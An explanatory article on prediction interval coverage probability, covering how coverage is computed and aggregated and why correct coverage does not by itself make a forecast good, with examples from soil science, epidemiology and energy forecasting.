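# Prediction interval coverage probability and the trade-off between coverage and sharpness

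## Prediction intervals, coverage and width

A prediction interval is a range, from a lower bound l to an upper bound u, that a forecaster expects to contain a future observation with a stated probability. Economists issue such intervals for exchange rates, meteorologists for wind speed, and soil scientists for the acidity of unsampled ground. The prediction interval coverage probability (PICP) is the share of test observations that fall inside their prediction intervals. It is used to check the stated probability, which was right if, for example, 90% intervals contain about 90% of outcomes. Such intervals may still be of little use, because a forecaster can raise coverage by widening them. Judging interval forecasts therefore requires both coverage and width, and much of the literature concerns how to weigh one against the other.

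Schmidinger and Heuvelink give an example in *Validation of uncertainty predictions in digital soil mapping*. Digital soil mapping predicts soil properties across a region from a limited number of samples and data on factors such as climate, vegetation and land cover. If the 90% prediction interval for soil pH at some location runs from 5.3 to 7.1, the mapmaker is claiming a 90% chance that the true pH there lies between those limits.

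Such an interval usually summarises a predictive distribution, a probability distribution over all the values the observation could take. Its cumulative distribution function F(x) gives the forecast probability that the observation will be x or less. The p-quantile is the value x at which F(x) = p. If the predictive distribution for the pH is normal with mean 6.2 and standard deviation 0.55, its 0.05-quantile is 5.3 and its 0.95-quantile is 7.1. The interval between them is called central because it leaves equal probability, 5%, below and above it. In general, a central interval with stated probability 1 − α runs from the α/2-quantile to the (1 − α/2)-quantile. The same distribution gives a central interval for any other probability; the 50% interval, for example, runs from about 5.8 to 6.6.

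Some methods assume a particular shape for the distribution. Kriging, a family of methods for interpolating between sampled places, typically assumes a normal distribution. Other methods, such as quantile regression, estimate a set of quantiles directly without assuming a shape.

A central 90% interval leaves 5% of the probability on each side, but a 90% interval could also leave 2% below and 8% above. A reader who sees only the two bounds and the figure "90%" cannot tell which kind it is. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) centres its analysis on this problem. For a distribution with a single peak, the shortest 90% interval has equal probability density at its two ends. This is also the central interval when the distribution is normal, but the two differ when it is skewed, so two forecasters with identical beliefs can publish different bounds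 if one reports the shortest interval and the other reports the central one.

### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

A confidence interval concerns a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the mean of a population. A prediction interval concerns a single new observation. Dybowski and Roberts (2001), in *Confidence Intervals and Prediction Intervals for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, set the two formulas side by side for a sample of N values with mean v̄ and standard deviation s:

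- 95% confidence interval for the population mean: v̄ ± t · s · √(1/N)
- 95% prediction interval for the next value: v̄ ± t · s · √(1/N + 1)

Here t is the critical value of Student's t-distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom, close to 2 unless the sample is very small. The 1/N term reflects uncertainty about the mean and shrinks as N grows, while the extra 1 reflects the scatter of individual values, which more data cannot reduce. For 25 pH measurements with a standard deviation of 0.5, the confidence interval extends 0.21 on either side of the mean and the prediction interval extends 1.05. With 2,500 measurements, the confidence interval shrinks to 0.02 on either side, but the prediction interval shrinks only to 0.98.

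The same split holds in regression, where the mean depends on the inputs. In *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, Heskes writes the prediction error as the gap between the model's output and the true mean, plus the noise around that mean. A confidence interval accounts for only the gap, while a prediction interval accounts for both, so the prediction interval always encloses the confidence interval.

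Confusing confidence intervals with prediction intervals makes a coverage check invalid. In the example above, the 95% confidence interval would be expected to contain about 31% of new pH measurements if it were based on 25 measurements, and 3% if it were based on 2,500. These low shares would not mean the intervals were wrong, because confidence intervals aren't designed to contain single observations.

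### Nominal coverage, true coverage and PICP

The forecaster chooses the nominal coverage, 1 − α, which is the stated probability that an observation will fall inside its interval. True coverage is the share of observations that would fall inside their intervals over an unlimited number of comparable cases. It cannot be observed, but PICP estimates it as the share of observations in a finite test set that fell inside their intervals.

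In *Using Additional Criteria for Measuring the Quality of Predictions and Their Uncertainties*, Malone, de Gruijter and colleagues (2011) tested the 95% prediction intervals of a soil pH map covering about 220 square kilometres of the Lower Hunter Valley in Australia. True coverage here is the proportion of the mapped area where the interval contains the actual pH. Measuring it exactly would require sampling the entire area, so the researchers estimated it from soil cores taken at 100 random sites, 25 in each of four zones of equal area. In the top 5 cm, the intervals covered an estimated 96% of the area, which agrees with the nominal 95%. At 30 to 60 cm, they covered an estimated 74%, give or take 9 percentage points. This 21-point shortfall is too large to be explained by the random choice of sites, so the map understated its uncertainty at that depth. Malone and colleagues attributed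 much of the shortfall to bias in the underlying predictions, which had carried over into the intervals.

The word "probability" in the name can be confusing. *Confidence Estimation Methods for Neural Networks* (Papadopoulos, Edwards and Murray, 2000) defines PICP as the probability that the target lies within the interval, but computes it as the percentage of test points whose targets do. This percentage is an estimate of the true coverage probability, and the two can differ substantially when the test set is small.

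### Why the test data must be new

A fitted model captures some of the noise in its training data. Its errors are therefore smaller on those data than on new cases, and prediction intervals based on the training errors are too narrow.

Heskes measured the effect in a small synthetic experiment. He trained an ensemble of 25 neural networks on 50 data points and constructed intervals with a nominal coverage of 68% in two ways. The simpler method estimated the noise from errors on the training points and ignored uncertainty about the mean. Its intervals contained only 58% of 1,000 new test points. The second method used errors on points that a given network had not seen and allowed for uncertainty about the mean. Its intervals contained 65%. Heskes attributes the difference mainly to the choice of errors. Measuring errors on unseen points did not require setting data aside, because each network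 trained on a random resample of the 50 points, drawn with replacement, which omits any given point about 37% of the time.

This is one artificial problem with one training set, so the exact figures are weak evidence, but the direction of the result matches theory. The experiment also suggests why the fault is easy to overlook. If Heskes had checked the simpler method on its own 50 training points, the PICP would probably have been near 68%, because the method had set its widths from its errors on those points.

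The usual remedy is to split the data. Schmidinger and Heuvelink divided 2,016 soil samples at random into 75% for fitting and 25% for testing, and repeated the split 25 times. A random split guards against overfitting but not against an unrepresentative set of samples, because the test part has the same bias as the whole. Malone and colleagues prefer a new probability sample, in which every place on the map has a known chance of selection. In their earlier work, which used data splitting, observed coverage nearly matched nominal coverage at every level from 5% to 99%, whereas the new cores from the Hunter Valley showed the shortfall at depth. Because the two studies mapped different soil properties, this contrast illustrates their argument but does not prove it.

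### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration, also known as reliability, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Sharpness is the narrowness of the forecast intervals or distributions. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) points out that calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, while sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone. A forecaster can therefore measure an interval's width before the outcome is known, but needs observations to assess calibration.

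Their formal setting is a series of cases t = 1, 2, and so on. In each case the observation comes from a true distribution G_t, which nobody sees, and the forecaster issues a predictive distribution F_t. A forecaster is ideal if F_t = G_t every time. Of the several modes of calibration they distinguish, probabilistic calibration is the one that matters for coverage. It requires that, for every p between 0 and 1, the average of G_t(F_t⁻¹(p)) over many cases tends to p. Here F_t⁻¹(p) is the forecaster's p-quantile, and G_t of that value is the true probability that the observation falls at or below it. In the long run, then, 5% of observations should fall below the forecaster's 5% quantile, 95% below the 95% quantile, and likewise for every other quantile. The central 90% interval runs between those two quantiles, so its long-run coverage is 95% − 5% = 90%, as it should be.

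Gneiting and colleagues state the aim of forecasting as "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration". A scenario from their paper shows why calibration alone is not enough. The current state of the atmosphere is a number μ_t, drawn afresh each time from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the observation is normal with mean μ_t and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ_t and issues 90% intervals of width 3.29. A climatological forecaster ignores the current state and always issues the long-run distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 2 and gives 90% intervals of width 4.65. Both have a true coverage of exactly 90%, so only the width of their intervals distinguishes them. Calibration has to come first because a forecaster who put sharpness first could shrink every interval to a point.

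The aim of maximising sharpness subject to calibration rests partly on a conjecture, which Gneiting and colleagues state in deliberately loose terms, that doing so is equivalent to finding the ideal forecast. In one version, a sufficiently calibrated forecast must be at least as spread out as the ideal one. Gneiting and colleagues show that probabilistic calibration alone is too weak to guarantee this.

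The corresponding rule for intervals is to discard those with the wrong coverage and prefer whichever of the rest is shortest on average. Askanazi and colleagues work out a justification for this rule and then criticise it. Applied strictly, it rejects any forecast whose true coverage is even slightly below the nominal level, and it cannot rank two such forecasts. Real forecasts seldom have exactly the nominal coverage, so the rule is more useful for constructing an interval than for choosing between two existing ones.

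### Where the measure and its name came from

Several fields developed coverage checks in different ways. Askanazi and colleagues trace the statistical work on comparing intervals back at least to Aitchison and Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. Winkler's loss function, which they describe as the most commonly used for interval forecasts, is the width of the interval plus a penalty that grows with how far the observed value falls outside it. It therefore accounts for both width and misses, whereas PICP measures only the share of observed values that fall inside their intervals.

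In econometrics, Christoffersen (1998) objected in *Evaluating interval forecasts* that most researchers tested only whether the overall share of hits was correct, even when the variability of the errors plainly changed over time. He also required hits to occur independently of one another, each with probability 1 − α. Suppose that 90% intervals for an exchange rate miss on 10 days out of 100, and that all ten misses fall in one turbulent fortnight. The overall share of hits is exactly 90%, but the intervals failed when their users most needed them. Christoffersen's criterion detects this failure because the misses are clustered.

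Geostatistics, the statistics of quantities that vary over space, has a graphical check of coverage called the accuracy plot. Deutsch introduced it in 1996, according to the programming notebook *Interactive Uncertainty Checking*. It plots the proportion of withheld data inside central intervals against the stated probability, over a range of probabilities, so a well-calibrated model follows the diagonal. Deutsch also condensed the plot into a single "goodness" score, which *How does Poisson kriging compare to the popular BYM model* applies to maps of disease risk. The score is 1 minus the average gap between observed and stated proportions, with a gap counted double when coverage is too low. Intervals that cover 85% instead of 90% therefore lower the score twice as much as intervals that cover 95%. Goovaerts (2001), in *Geostatistical modelling of uncertainty in soil science*, added a criterion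 for how narrow the intervals that contain the true value are.

It is unclear who coined the name "Prediction Interval Coverage Probability". Papadopoulos and colleagues used it, along with the abbreviation PICP, in a 2000 comparison of neural-network methods. They did not present the measure as new, and referred readers to a 1997 paper by Hwang and Ding on prediction intervals for neural networks. In hydrology the term goes back at least to 2006, when Shrestha and Solomatine listed it among the keywords of *Machine learning approaches for estimation of prediction interval for the model output*. Soil scientists credit different sources. Malone and colleagues cite Shrestha and Solomatine along with a 2010 paper by Tranter and colleagues, while Schmidinger and Heuvelink cite Goovaerts. The name did not originate in hydrology in 2006, since Papadopoulos and colleagues had already used it, but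 they may have taken it from earlier work.

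## Computing coverage at one site and across many sites

Suppose a site has n test observations, y_1 to y_n, and the forecaster issued an interval from l_i to u_i for each one. Then

PICP = (1/n) Σ 1{l_i ≤ y_i ≤ u_i}

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of observations that fall within their intervals. Suppose the 90% interval for soil pH is 5.3 to 7.1 at each of four sites, and samples from them have pH 5.9, 6.4, 7.1 and 7.3. The first three meet the condition, so PICP is 3/4, or 75%.

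### Values on the boundary

The third sample lies exactly on the upper bound and counts as a hit because the formula uses ≤, which is the usual convention. Schmidinger and Heuvelink follow it, as do *Rapid and accurate mosquito abundance forecasting with Aedes-AI neural networks* (2024) and *Metrics for Conformal Prediction*, from the documentation of MAPIE, a software package for prediction intervals. But *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) defines coverage with strict inequalities, l_i < y_i < u_i, which would make the third sample a miss and lower PICP to 50%.

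The choice makes no difference when outcomes are continuous and finely measured, because almost none will equal a bound. It matters when many outcomes share the same few values. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, give the general rule. If l is a correct α/2-quantile, the probability of an outcome strictly below l is at most α/2, and the probability of one at or below l is at least α/2. The same holds in mirror image at the upper bound. Subtracting both tails from 1 gives

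P(l < Y < u) ≤ 1 − α ≤ P(l ≤ Y ≤ u)

A correct interval therefore has at least its nominal coverage if outcomes that fall on a bound count as hits, and at most its nominal coverage if they do not. The two coverage figures are equal only when no outcome falls on a bound.

### Counts and zeros

With small counts the gap can be very large. Suppose daily admissions to a small ward follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, with a mean of 1, and the forecaster knows this. No whole number has a cumulative probability of exactly 5% or 95%, so the forecaster takes the smallest count that reaches each level, which gives a central 90% interval from 0 to 3. This interval covers 98.1% of days if the bounds are included, but only 55.2% if they are excluded, since that leaves only the counts 1 and 2. Neither figure is near 90%, even though the forecaster has the correct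 distribution.

A test that requires coverage to equal the nominal level exactly will therefore reject good forecasts of counts. Ullah (2026), in *Multiscale Sequential Auditing of Quantile Regression with Point Masses*, shows this with survey data on how often people had visited a doctor in the previous two weeks. The forecast median was zero visits for all 2,595 people in the test set, and 80.2% of them had made none. A median is valid as long as no more than half of outcomes lie below it and no more than half lie above it, and here the shares were 0% and 19.8%. Ullah's test of those two conditions raised no alarm, whereas a test for exactly 50% of outcomes at or below the median raised one after 28 people.

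Counting each boundary value as half a hit does not solve the problem, since it would give 76.6% in the ward example. Using the full predictive distribution with a random draw does. An observed count of 0 covers the cumulative probabilities from 0 to 0.368, a count of 1 covers those from 0.368 to 0.736, and so on. The evaluator draws a number uniformly from the range for the observed count and scores a hit if it lies between 0.05 and 0.95. A correct forecast then scores exactly 90% in the long run. However, the random draw adds some noise, and the evaluator needs the whole distribution, which is rarely published with the intervals.

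Zeros that are trivial to forecast cause a different problem. A solar plant produces nothing at night, so any sensible interval for 2 a.m. runs from 0 to 0. If a forecaster covers 80% of daylight hours and half of all hours are dark, including the nights raises PICP to 90%. If coverage were counted with strict inequalities, every night hour would be a miss and PICP would fall to 40%. Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues avoid both distortions in *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) by computing their metrics over daylight hours only.

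Some zeros are censored data, meaning that they stand for values too small for the instrument to measure. Suppose a laboratory records any concentration below 0.5 as zero, and the forecast interval runs from 0.2 to 0.9. A true concentration of 0.4 lies inside the interval, but the recorded zero lies outside it. The evaluator can censor the forecast too by replacing any bound below 0.5 with zero. The interval then runs from 0 to 0.9 and contains the recorded value, if values on the boundary count as inside.

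### Missing observations

PICP can use only the cases that have both an interval and an observation. Schmidinger and Heuvelink dropped two of their 2,018 soil samples because the map data used for prediction had gaps at those locations, which could hardly have affected the result. Larger gaps can affect it, especially if they occur when forecasting is hardest. For example, if a wind mast ices up in storms, 50 of 1,000 hourly readings might be missing. If the intervals cover 855 of the remaining 950, PICP is 90%. With all 1,000 readings, it could have been anywhere from 85.5%, if the intervals covered none of the 50 missing values, to 90.5%, if they covered all of them. This range can be reported in one line, without any assumption about coverage during the storms.

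Missing forecasts can also affect comparisons between forecasters. In *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) describe software that drops incomplete rows automatically. They advise first checking how many forecasts there are for each model, because gaps can distort the evaluation if they are related to performance. Their example data on COVID-19 deaths include 119 forecasts from one model and 128 from each of the other three. A model with no forecasts for the difficult weeks will tend to look better calibrated than one with forecasts for every week. The simplest remedy is to compare the models only on cases that all of them forecast. Newer versions of the software offer this option, according to the package's R-universe page.

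### Forecast horizons

A forecast's horizon is the time between issuing it and the moment it refers to. Coverage often falls as the horizon lengthens, so a single coverage figure for all horizons depends on how many forecasts there are at each. In *Interpretable models for forecasting high-dimensional functional time series*, Shang and Jiménez-Varón (2026) forecast death rates in Japan's 47 prefectures from one to ten years ahead. For women, the 95% intervals from one of their methods covered 88.2% of outcomes one year ahead and 55.5% ten years ahead, with an average of 79.5% over the ten horizons.

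That average gives every horizon the same weight, although the ten-year test period contained ten one-year-ahead forecasts, nine two-year-ahead forecasts and only one ten-year-ahead forecast. Weighting every forecast equally raises the figure to 84.0%. The low coverage at the ten-year horizon comes from a single forecast for 2023, one of the pandemic years that Shang and Jiménez-Varón warn may have disrupted mortality patterns, so it could be due to the year as much as the horizon.

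A better design is to issue forecasts on many dates and compute coverage separately at each horizon. *A COVINDEX based on a GAM beta regression model* (2021) refitted its model every day from February to May 2021 and forecast the share of positive COVID-19 tests in Italy for the next 14 days, giving about 120 forecasts at each horizon. Coverage was above 90% at every horizon in the first week and between 85% and 90% in the second, with most of the misses at abrupt turns in the epidemic.

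*Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026) gives one coverage figure per age group, from a single 14-day forecast issued on 17 July 2022. Each figure combines 14 horizons with one observation each, so a single miss lowers it by about 7 percentage points. Coverage was below the nominal 95% in all four age groups, but the data are insufficient to determine whether the shortfall occurred across the whole forecast or came from the later days.

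### The reliability plot

PICP at one nominal level checks only one pair of quantiles. A reliability plot, which geostatisticians call an accuracy plot, checks many levels at once, with PICP on the vertical axis and nominal coverage on the horizontal axis. Points above the diagonal mean the intervals were too wide, because they contained more outcomes than they should have, and points below it mean they were too narrow.

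The table shows what to expect from a normal forecast that has the right mean but the wrong standard deviation.

| Nominal coverage | True coverage if the standard deviation is 20% too large | True coverage if it is 20% too small |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 41% |
| 80% | 88% | 69% |
| 90% | 95% | 81% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 96% |

The curve bows away from the diagonal in the middle and meets it at both ends, because a 0% interval contains nothing and a 100% interval contains everything. For the forecast that is too wide, an evaluator who looked only at 99% intervals would see a gap of less than 1 percentage point and could easily overlook it.

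Other faults show up only at high nominal levels, so checking the 50% interval alone would miss them. Schmidinger and Heuvelink tested a neural network that estimates quantiles of soil pH. Its coverage was close to nominal up to the 60% interval, but its 99% intervals contained only about 79% of the samples.

One sentence in the methods section of their preprint reverses the two labels, describing points below the diagonal as over-pessimistic (intervals too wide) and points above it as over-optimistic (intervals too narrow). The results section uses the terms correctly. It calls the intervals from another method, quantile regression forest, over-pessimistic because their PICP was in places about 5 percentage points above the diagonal. Bosse and colleagues also give the correct reading, explaining that a curve shifted to the left of the diagonal, and therefore above it, comes from intervals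 that are too wide.

Central intervals from one distribution are nested, so an outcome inside the 50% interval is also inside the 90% interval. Neighbouring points on the plot therefore share most of their data, and ten points above the diagonal are not ten separate pieces of evidence. When the outcome is a count, even a perfect forecast can lie well above the diagonal. In the ward example, the central 50% interval runs from 0 to 2 and covers 92% of days.

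### Pooled coverage, site-averaged coverage and the spread between sites

With several sites, the evaluator has to decide how to combine their results. Suppose there are J sites, and site j has n_j observations and coverage PICP_j.

- Pooled coverage is the total number of hits divided by the total number of observations, Σ n_j PICP_j / Σ n_j. It gives the chance that an observation picked at random from the test set fell inside its interval.
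- Site-averaged coverage is (1/J) Σ PICP_j. It gives the coverage to expect at a site picked at random.
- The distribution of the site PICPs, on a histogram or a map, shows how much coverage varies between sites and where it is poor.

Take four invented weather stations with 90% prediction intervals.

| Station | Observations | Hits | PICP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 870 | 87.0% |
| B | 200 | 190 | 95.0% |
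| C | 20 | 20 | 100.0% |
| D | 10 | 8 | 80.0% |
| Pooled | 1,230 | 1,088 | 88.5% |
| Site-averaged | | | 90.5% |

Pooled coverage is below the 90% target and site-averaged coverage is above it, so two evaluators using the same 1,230 observations could disagree on whether the intervals are slightly too narrow or slightly too wide. Station A supplies 81% of the observations and pulls the pooled figure towards its own coverage of 87%. In the site average, it has a weight of only 25%, the same as station D, which has ten observations.

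The gap between the two summaries has an exact expression:

pooled − site-averaged = Cov(n_j, PICP_j) / n̄

Here n̄ is the mean number of observations per site, and the covariance is taken over the J sites with divisor J. In the example, the covariance is −628.75 percentage points times observations and n̄ is 307.5, which gives −2.0 points. The summaries agree when the number of observations per site is uncorrelated with coverage, as when all sites have the same number. They differ here because the station with by far the most data has below-average coverage.

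The two summaries also differ in how much they depend on the smallest sites. One more miss at station D would lower the site average by 2.5 points, from above the target to below it, but would lower pooled coverage by less than 0.1 points. Neither summary shows whether the four stations differ in true coverage or only appear to because some have so few observations.

Neither average shows how much coverage varies between sites. Two stations with 80% and 100% coverage average 90%, the same as two stations that both have 90%. Here the four site PICPs range from 80% to 100%, and a map could show whether the sites with low coverage have something in common, such as being on the coast.

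### Choosing the weights

Both averages are weighted means, Σ w_j PICP_j, with weights that sum to 1. Pooling makes w_j proportional to the number of observations at site j, and site-averaging sets every w_j to 1/J. The right weights depend on how the coverage figure will be used.

Pooled coverage estimates how often future intervals will contain the outcome across the whole network, provided that future observations come from the sites in the same proportions as the test data. Those proportions can easily change. If station A has 1,000 observations only because it opened years before the others, and all four stations will now report every hour, each will supply a quarter of future observations. The site average then estimates even network-wide coverage better than pooled coverage does.

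Site-averaged coverage suits someone who will use the forecasts at one site but does not yet know which, or who must provide the same service at every site. It applies to untested sites only if they resemble the tested ones.

A map user may care about coverage over land rather than over observations or stations, in which case each station should be weighted by the share of the area it represents. If stations A to D represent 10%, 20%, 20% and 50% of a region, area-weighted coverage is 87.7%, a third figure from the same data. For forecasts of disease or air pollution, population may be the better weight. In Malone and colleagues' Hunter Valley survey, zones of equal area supplied equal numbers of soil cores, so the pooled coverage is already area-weighted. Where stations were placed for convenience, along roads or near towns, area weights correct for uneven numbers but provide no information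 about terrain without stations.

### How published studies aggregate

Studies that cover many places often compute coverage for each place and then average the results. Moradi and colleagues tested forecasts for 1,149 solar sites in three US power systems, computed every metric per site, and averaged the results within each system. Because all the sites have hourly records for the same year, pooling the forecasts would probably have given similar figures. Shang and Jiménez-Varón also took a simple average over prefectures, each of which had the same number of forecasts. *COVID-19 forecasts using Internet search information in the United States* tabulates coverage for the 51 areas it treats as states and reports an average of 88.2% for nominal 95% intervals one week ahead.

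Moradi and colleagues also report coverage for the total output of each system, which is easy to mistake for pooled coverage. Pooled coverage combines hits and misses from the forecasts for individual sites, while system coverage is calculated from a separate set of intervals for the sum of their output. The two can differ widely. In the Texas system, the original 90% intervals covered 47.9% of outcomes at the average site and 77.5% for the system total.

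Users can pool coverage across sites without noticing if their software does so by default. The coverage function in the package that Bosse and colleagues describe computes one figure per model by default, according to its help page, *Get quantile and interval coverage values for quantile-based forecasts*. If the data include several locations and horizons, that figure pools all of them unless the user asks for a breakdown.

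Other studies report coverage for groups of locations, or count the locations where one model has better coverage than another. *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* has separate calibration tables for locations with high, medium and low mortality, and for all locations together. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* breaks down the coverage of 90% intervals by disease and spatial scale. *Local Influenza Forecasts Outperform State-Level Forecasts in the United States* compares two kinds of forecast in each local area and reports that the local models had better coverage in most areas. Such a count weights every area equally, regardless of the size of the difference in coverage.

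A histogram of site PICPs shows how coverage varies between sites, which an average does not. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) plots one for all US counties. Mean coverage was 95.0% from 11 April to 10 May 2020 and 97.0% from 11 May to 20 June, but the median was 100% in both periods, so in at least half of the counties the intervals never missed. The researchers explain that many counties had few or no deaths early in the pandemic, which made their counts easy to cover. They also plotted a histogram for the 700 counties with at least 10 deaths by 11 June, where coverage was a harder test.

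## Why correct coverage does not make a forecast good

A correct forecast of a continuous outcome has the right coverage in the long run, so a PICP far from the nominal level points to a fault. But 90% intervals can contain 90% of outcomes and still be much wider than necessary, miss mostly on one side, or be too wide at one site and too narrow at another.

### Four forecasters with nearly equal coverage

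The ideal and climatological forecasters described earlier come from a simulation in which Gneiting and colleagues compared four forecasters over 10,000 cases. In each case, the observation is normally distributed with mean μ and variance 1, where μ is the current state of the atmosphere.

- The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the true distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution.
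- The unfocused forecaster knows μ but blurs it. A coin toss decides between +1 and −1, and the forecast is an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy shifted by that amount.
- Hamill's forecaster, named after an example that Hamill published in 2001, hands each case at random to one of three students, who all know μ. One centres the forecast half a unit too high and another half a unit too low. The third centres it correctly but uses a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.

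| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 |

Coverage barely distinguishes the ideal, climatological, unfocused and Hamill's forecasters. With 10,000 independent cases, PICP for the 90% intervals has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The climatological forecaster's extra 0.7 points are due to chance, since its true coverage is exactly 90%. The 50% intervals covered 51.2% of outcomes for the ideal forecaster, 51.3% for the climatological, 50.1% for the unfocused and 50.9% for Hamill's, so ranking them by closeness to 50% would put the ideal forecaster third.

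The climatological intervals are 41% wider than the ideal ones, and the other two sets are 10% to 12% wider. Scores that account for both calibration and sharpness rank the four sets in the same order as width does.

The extra width can come from a lack of information or from poor use of it, and PICP does not distinguish the two. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, call a forecast ideal relative to a set of information if it makes the best possible use of that information. The climatological forecast is ideal for someone who knows nothing about the current state, and only more information could improve it. The unfocused forecaster and Hamill's students have all the information they need but use it badly.

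### Misses on one side

Suppose 9% of outcomes fall below a central 90% interval and 1% fall above it. PICP is still 90%, although each tail should hold 5%. Schmidinger and Heuvelink use this example to argue that soil scientists should not rely on PICP alone. They trace the objection to Pinson and Tastu (2014). In some of their own soil maps, they also found one-sided bias that PICP had not revealed.

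The fault matters most to people who use only one bound. A grid operator might keep enough reserve power to cope if wind output drops to the lower bound of its interval. The operator expects output to fall below that bound 5% of the time, but this happens 9% of the time.

Bias alone usually lowers PICP, but intervals that are too wide can offset it and bring coverage back to the correct level. If a normal forecast has the right standard deviation but a mean half a standard deviation too high, its central 90% interval covers only 86% of outcomes. If the interval is also 12% too wide, coverage returns to 90%, with 9% of outcomes below the interval and 1% above.

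One check that reveals the bias is quantile coverage, the share of observations at or below a given forecast quantile. In the example, 9% of observations lie below the 5% quantile and 99% lie below the 95% quantile, so both bounds are too high. An evaluator who has only the bounds can make this check by counting the misses below and above the interval separately. This count works only for central intervals, because other 90% intervals may have unequal tails by design.

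The other check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast probability of a value at or below the one that occurred. If the forecast for soil pH is normal with mean 6.2 and standard deviation 0.55, and the sample has a pH of 6.75, the PIT value is 0.84. Correct forecasts of a continuous outcome give PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat apart from chance variation. A U shape often means the forecast distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle often means they are too wide, and a slope often means they are biased. In the example, a histogram with 20 bins would have 9% of the values in its lowest bin and 1% in its highest, where each should have 5%. The PICP of the 90% interval is the total share in the 18 middle bins.

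Both checks still average over all cases, so opposite biases can cancel. The PIT histograms of all four simulated forecasters were nearly flat. When the unfocused forecaster's coin gives +1, the 90% interval runs from 1.34 below μ to 2.34 above it, and the observation falls below the interval 9% of the time and above it 1% of the time. When the coin gives −1, these percentages are reversed. Over all cases, 5% of observations fall on each side of the interval, which is the correct rate for a central 90% interval.

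Gneiting and colleagues detected this forecaster's flaw by comparing the average of its predictive distributions with the distribution of the observations. Its forecasts were too spread out on average, as were those of Hamill's forecaster. The climatological forecaster passed this check too.

### Errors that cancel between groups

Conditional coverage is coverage within a subset of cases. The PICP is the average of the subsets' coverages, weighted by their size, so intervals that cover 99% of one half of the cases and 81% of the other have a PICP of 90%. Hamill's forecaster comes close to the nominal level in the same way, because the two biased students have a true coverage of about 86% and the third has about 97%, which averages 89.4%.

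A forecaster who ignores the seasons can still achieve correct coverage over the whole year. Suppose a temperature forecast's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1°C in the summer half of the year and 2°C in the winter half. An interval of ±2.6°C all year covers 99% of summer outcomes and 81% of winter ones, which averages to 90%. For 90% coverage in each season, the summer intervals are almost 60% wider than they need to be and the winter ones are about 20% too narrow. The same arithmetic applies to a sheltered site and an exposed one with equal numbers of observations, if their errors differ in the same way.

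Prediction intervals can have close to the intended coverage overall but cover too little in some conditions and too much in others. In *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, He and Yang (2026) forecast hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with 90% intervals. They used split conformal prediction, which sets the width of the intervals from a model's past errors. Coverage over the last 2,000 hours was 90.3%. When they divided those hours into four groups by the values of two input variables, coverage was 80.7% in one group and between 98.5% and 100% in the other three. For hourly output at a Texas wind farm, the same method's coverage was 92.3% overall but ranged from 79.1% to 95.0% across groups.

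He and Yang's own method gives more weight to past errors from cases with similar inputs. One version covered between 88.4% and 91.3% of outcomes in every region of both data sets, with intervals that were 12% narrower on average. Slightly lower overall coverage accounts for some of the narrowing, especially at the wind farm, but most of it probably came from no longer making the intervals for easy cases wider than necessary.

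### Grouping cases by the size of the outcome

Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2025), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, examined coverage separately for small and large outcomes. Most months in most countries have no deaths from armed conflict, while a few have thousands, and those few matter most to relief agencies.

Their simulation imitates this skew with 10,000 outcomes drawn from log-normal distributions, meaning the logarithms of the outcomes are normally distributed. They fitted a model to half the cases, used a quarter to set the interval widths, and tested the 90% intervals on the remaining quarter. They then sorted the test cases by outcome size into four equal groups.

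| Method | All cases | Smallest quarter | Second | Third | Largest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal prediction | 90% | 99% | 98% | 99% | 64% |
| Log-normal model | 90% | 82% | 98% | 98% | 82% |
| Quantile regression | 90% | 82% | 98% | 98% | 82% |
| Conformal, two outcome ranges | 90% | 89% | 91% | 100% | 80% |
| Conformal, four outcome ranges | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

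All five methods have correct overall coverage, but only the last has 90% coverage in every quarter. Standard conformal prediction puts the same margin around every prediction. Errors in this simulation grow with the size of the prediction, so the margin is too wide for small predictions and too narrow for large ones.

The last two rows come from the method that Randahl and colleagues propose. For each possible value of the outcome, it compares the error the forecast would have with past errors from the same range of outcomes, and includes the value in the interval unless that error would be among the largest 10%. With two ranges, coverage is correct in each half of the outcomes, but in the upper half it averages 100% in the third quarter and 80% in the largest. More ranges make coverage more even but widen the intervals.

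The results on real conflict data were similar. The data give the number of deaths by country and month from 2000 to 2022, and about 87% of the values are zero. Over 1,000 random splits, standard conformal intervals covered 92% of all values and 98% of the zeros, but only 52% of the non-zero values. Setting the width separately for zeros and non-zeros brought coverage to 90% in both groups.

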